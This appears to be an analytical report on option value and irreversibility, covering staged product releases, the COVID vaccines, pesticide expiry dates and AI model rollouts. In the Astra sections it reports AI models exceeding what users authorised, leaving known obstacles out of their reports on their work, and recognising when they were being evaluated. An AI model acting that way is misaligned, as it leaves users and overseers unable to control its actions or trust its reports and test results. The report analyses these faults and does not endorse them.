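Economists call the advantage of keeping a choice open "option value", and have tried to measure it. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered whether to build on wild land. An owner who waits can still build next year, but building destroys wilderness that cannot be restored. If the owner may learn more about the land's value in the meantime, the chance to use that knowledge is a reason to wait, even for someone who doesn't mind risk.

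The French economist Claude Henry reached a similar conclusion in the same year. He showed that planners who replace uncertain outcomes with their averages choose the irreversible option too often. According to the OECD, the argument applies only when outcomes are uncertain, a choice is irreversible and there is an opportunity to learn.

The following example is this report's own, with invented numbers. A new product is good with probability 0.9 and brings a benefit of 10 in each period. With probability 0.1 it is harmful and causes a loss of 50 in each period. There are two periods, and everyone learns the truth after the first, whether or not the product is on sale. The average result of a period on sale is

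0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4

If the maker knows whether a product is harmful and can keep a harmful one out of use, the average for a period is 0.9 × 10 = 9.

| Choice | First period | Second period | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release now, and recall every unit if the product is harmful | 4 | 9 | 13 |
| Wait, then release only a good product | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| Release now, with no possibility of recall | 4 | 4 | 8 |

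Waiting one period has an expected value of 9, compared with 8 for an irrevocable release now, because in one case out of ten the planner learns that the product is harmful and cancels it. Without that learning, a release one period later would be worth 4, so learning adds 5. Waiting also gives up the 4 that the first period would have brought, which leaves a net advantage of 1. A planner who used only averages would compare 8 with 4 and release now.

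Economists use "option value" for both figures, which can make studies hard to compare. The version that goes back to Arrow, Fisher and Henry, usually called quasi-option value, measures what learning is worth to someone who waits (Traeger, 2014, *On option values in environmental and resource economics*). In this example, it is 5. The version common in finance measures the net value of waiting, which is 1.

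Most real recalls fall between the extremes in the table. If the maker can recall only a share c of the units of a harmful product, the release is worth

13 − 5(1 − c)

This is more than the 9 from waiting when c is above 0.2, so even a fairly poor recall is enough to justify release in this example. The completion rate for American cars, roughly two thirds, is well above that threshold, while the 6% that CPSC reported for household goods already in people's homes is below it.

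The threshold depends heavily on how bad the harm is. If the harmful product causes a loss of 100 a period, the average result of a period on sale is −1. Even with a perfect recall, releasing the product is then worth 8, less than the 9 from waiting, because the recall comes after a full period of harm.

The company that makes the decision may also gain and lose different amounts than society does. Suppose it receives the whole benefit but pays for only a fifth of the harm. With the original loss of 50, an irrevocable release is then worth 16 to the company and waiting is worth 9, although waiting is better for society. *Options, Quasi Options, and the Opportunity to Develop a Resource* similarly concludes that private decision-makers invest more in projects that damage the environment than is best for society.

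### Learning without a release

The example assumes that people learn the truth even if they wait. If only a release can reveal the truth, a planner who waits one period learns nothing. Waiting is then worth only 4, less than the 8 from an irrevocable release.

Usually there is some chance, q, that tests or other people's experience will reveal the truth without a release. Waiting is then worth 4 + 5q. A release with a recall of share c is worth 8 + 5c, which is the earlier formula rearranged. Waiting is better only if

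q > 0.8 + c

For a product that nobody can recall, c is 0, so waiting is justified only if the tests have more than an 80% chance of revealing the truth. If the maker can recall more than a fifth of the units, even perfect tests don't justify waiting. These thresholds come from the invented numbers, but in any version of the example, the case for waiting gets stronger with better testing and weaker with a better recall.

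Advocates of caution and advocates of release can agree on how likely a product is to be harmful and still disagree about whether another six months of testing would find the fault. Those who trust laboratory tests and outside audits will want to wait for the results, while those who think faults appear only in ordinary use will consider the delay wasted. Much of the argument over open-weight models is a disagreement of this kind.

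Advocates of release who argue that "we will only find out by trying" also have to assume that the possible harm is moderate. With a possible loss of 100 a period and no way to learn in advance, an irrevocable release is worth −2, while never releasing the product is worth 0.

### Irreversible losses on both sides

Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar, turned option value into a rule for regulators in a 2006 article, *Irreversible and Catastrophic*. He argues that when a harm is irreversible and regulators don't know how likely or large it is, they should pay to keep the ability to prevent it later, as an investor pays for a financial option. How much they should pay depends on what they might learn and what they give up in the meantime.

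For Sunstein, irreversibility matters when a loss is large and people cannot undo it at an acceptable cost, or when money cannot make up for it, as with the extinction of a species. He sets aside the trivial sense in which nearly everything is irreversible, even a wasted afternoon. He also gives a separate reason for precaution against possible catastrophes, which is that politicians tend to put off measures that cost money now and help people only in the distant future.

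But he rejects the stronger principle that people should avoid anything that might do serious harm, because precautions can do serious harm too. A power company that closes its coal plants early cannot get the money back if global warming turns out to be milder than expected. The OECD makes the same point about equipment with only one use, such as fishing boats. People can also die because of a delay, and this is the strongest objection to a general preference for waiting.

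Oliver Watson and colleagues estimated in 2022 that the COVID-19 vaccines had prevented 14.4 million deaths in their first year of use, counting only deaths that countries officially reported as COVID-19. A regulator who had waited another year for safety data could not have reversed those deaths.

Waiting would not have revealed much about the AstraZeneca vaccine's most serious side effect either. It caused dangerous blood clots in about 1 in 50,000 people under 50. A trial that vaccinated 12,000 such people would have had a 79% chance of producing no cases, and a longer trial would not have helped, because the clots appeared within weeks of the injection. Mass vaccination with it began in January 2021, and doctors recognised the problem about three months later. Nobody could take back an injection, but many countries stopped giving the vaccine to younger people.

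This case favoured release because the disease was killing thousands of people every day and the possible harm was limited to those who had the injection. The same argument is much weaker for an AI model whose main benefit is better spreadsheets, especially if an older model already does the job fairly well. It would be stronger for a model that could speed up the search for a cancer treatment.

### Releasing to a few people first

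A developer that cannot learn enough from tests may be able to learn from a small release. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, notes that some conclusions about option value change when development is a matter of degree. A staged release is an example of such development.

Suppose that the maker in the example releases the product irrevocably to a share s of users in the first period, and that a harmful product reveals itself in this group with probability q. If no fault appears, everyone gets the product in the second period. The plan is worth

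4 + 4s + 5q(1 − s)

With 1% of users and a fault that is certain to show, this comes to 8.99, which is better than the 8 from releasing to everyone at once or the 4 from waiting and learning nothing. But if the fault has only a 50% chance of showing, the plan is worth about 6.5, and releasing to everyone is better. The break-even chance is 80%, whatever the size of the group.

A first release to a small group is often unlikely to reveal a product's harms, for the same reasons that drug trials miss rare and slow ones. If a product injures 1 user in 10,000, the maker needs about 16,000 first users for an 80% chance of seeing at least one injury. Shorter stages delay the benefits less but are also less likely to reveal harm.

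In 2019, OpenAI released the weights of its text generator GPT-2 in stages because it feared that people would use the model to produce fake news. It published a small version in February, larger ones in May and August, and the full model, about 12 times the size of the first, in November. By then the company had found no strong evidence of misuse. The stages gave researchers time to study the smaller versions, but OpenAI did not fully control the schedule, because two graduate students published their own copy of the full-size model in August.

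On 30 September 2026, Google announced that it would withhold Gemini 4 Argon, a closed-weight model, from the public for now, as AFP reported in *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). It planned a staged release that began with trusted cyber defenders. Paying customers of Google's programming interface and subscribers to its AI Ultra plan were to follow, with no date for a general launch, according to Kanchwala (2026), in *Google Begins Phased Rollout Of Gemini 4 Argon, Starting With Cyber Defenders*.

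The restriction lasted 13 days. On 13 October Google announced that Argon was available for everyone (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Argon*). *Google Opens Global Public Access to Gemini 4 Argon App* (Okonji, 2026) cites a Google statement that the public launch followed initial safety testing with government and cybersecurity teams. Argon was therefore an ordinary public product well before December, and by mid-November Google had another model, Gemini 4 Carbon, on the market.

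In thirteen days, defenders can use a new model to find and fix some flaws in their own software before attackers get it, but that is far too little time to learn whether people become dependent on the model or take bad medical advice from it. The dates alone don't show whether the testers influenced the launch or just finished in time for it.

A developer's choice of first users also limits what it can learn. Security specialists are good at finding ways to misuse a model for hacking, but they are unlikely to ask it whether to stop taking their medication. The small group that tried OpenAI's flattering version of GPT-4o liked it.

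Companies often release to paying customers first for commercial reasons. In late November OpenAI brought GPT-6.2 to ordinary ChatGPT conversations for subscribers and business customers but gave no date for free users, according to GeekWeek's *Najmądrzejsza wersja ChatGPT już jest. OpenAI każe za to płacić*. This is technically a staged release, but people who pay may use a chatbot differently from the much larger group who don't.

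A developer can also release a model widely and restrict only its most dangerous abilities. OpenAI did this with GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, keeping the model's strongest cybersecurity functions for a small group of trusted testers, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Legitimate users outside the group, such as a hospital's security staff, cannot use the restricted functions, and the restriction fails if someone finds a way round the safeguards.

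### OpenAI holds back GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI was expected to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October, according to Gizchina's *OpenAI Drops GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Plans Over Safety Concerns* (2026), but in late September the company decided against it. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026) quotes its explanation that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the model fell short at staying within what users had authorised and at telling them what work it had done.

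If OpenAI had released the model and it had exceeded its instructions, OpenAI could have switched it off, but that would not have undone what the model had already done on other people's computers. OpenAI had also already found the fault in internal tests, so it did not need a release to learn more about it.

Customers lost little because they could keep using GPT-6 Astra, but OpenAI risked more. While GPT-6 Astra remained its best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 overtook it on some programming tests and Google's Carbon did so on a general index, according to Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026). On 17 November, about seven weeks after the decision, OpenAI skipped the withheld version and released GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI offers it through ChatGPT's work features, the programming tool Codex and the company's interface for developers, according to *Introducing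 GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

It is unclear how far GPT-6.2 Astra fixed the faults of GPT-6.1 Astra. According to OpenAI's safety report, quoted in thezvi's commentary *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, GPT-6.2 Astra performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of whether it behaves as intended, but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work. A similar fault was one of the two reasons OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra. But the comparison is with GPT-6 Astra, so GPT-6.2 Astra may still be better than the withheld model.

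OpenAI added safeguards. Bloomberg reports that the company briefly paused training its most capable systems and resumed only after cutting off their internet access. OpenAI also planned to offer the version with fewer cybersecurity refusals to a smaller group of approved users than before.

According to the safety report, GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than its predecessor of recognising when it was being evaluated. If a model behaves better in tests than in ordinary use, developers learn less from the tests, and the q in the earlier formula is lower than they think. That strengthens the claim that only a release can show how a model behaves. It also makes an irrevocable release more dangerous, because good test results are weaker evidence that the model is safe.

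### Expiry dates

A regulator can also approve a product for a limited time, so that the seller has to make the case again. The EU approves the active substances in pesticides this way, usually for up to 10 years at first. Without an expiry date, officials who want to remove a product have to start the process themselves and prove that it is harmful.

Reassessment costs money even for products that turn out to be safe, and it often takes longer than planned. The EU's approval of the weedkiller glyphosate was due to end in December 2022, but the safety assessment was late. Glyphosate got another year because EU law extends an approval by default when the delay isn't the applicant's fault, which makes an expiry date a much weaker safeguard. In November 2023 the European Commission renewed the approval for 10 more years, after member states had failed to agree on whether to renew it.

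The developer of a closed-weight model could announce an end date for each version when releasing it, so that customers could plan for a replacement. Customers would have to test and adapt their software more often, and some would probably ask for exceptions. For an open-weight model, an end date in the licence would affect only users who respect it.

### Fallbacks and second suppliers

Customers can prepare for a withdrawal too, most simply by keeping an older method working. When hackers locked the computers of the Norwegian aluminium maker Norsk Hydro in March 2019, many of its plants switched to manual operation and worked from paper. Some retired employees came back to help because they remembered how to work that way. The attack still cost the company tens of millions of dollars, but most of its plants kept producing.

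Norsk Hydro was partly lucky that such people were still around. A hospital that relies on AI to read scans would have to preserve the skill deliberately, for example by having its doctors work without AI one day a month. If they got a fifth less done on those days, the hospital would lose about 1% of its total output. That is a small loss for the protection it gives, and a written plan that staff have never tried is worth much less than regular practice. But a manager under pressure can easily cancel the practice days, and nobody knows how much practice is enough.

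A second supplier helps when the fault is in one company's product. In February 2022 Abbott, which made about 40% of the infant formula sold in the United States, recalled powder made at its largest US plant and stopped production there until June. Parents in many states searched for formula for months, and the government flew in supplies from Europe. The shortage was partly due to a federal programme that pays for about half of the country's formula. In each state the programme buys from a single company, in return for discounts worth more than a billion dollars a year. A second supplier would have made the recall easier to bear, but the programme would have lost some of that discount.

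Buyers of AI face a similar choice. A company with two suppliers has to connect its software to both models and check the answers of both. The Pentagon had to start doing this in a hurry when it removed Claude. A second supplier helps only when the two fail at different times. Suppose each supplier is unavailable 1% of the time. If the failures are independent, both are down 1 hour in 10,000. If a tenth of each supplier's failures have a common cause, such as a fault at a cloud company that hosts both models, both are down about 1 hour in 900. Only a fallback without AI helps against a weakness that all the leading models share.
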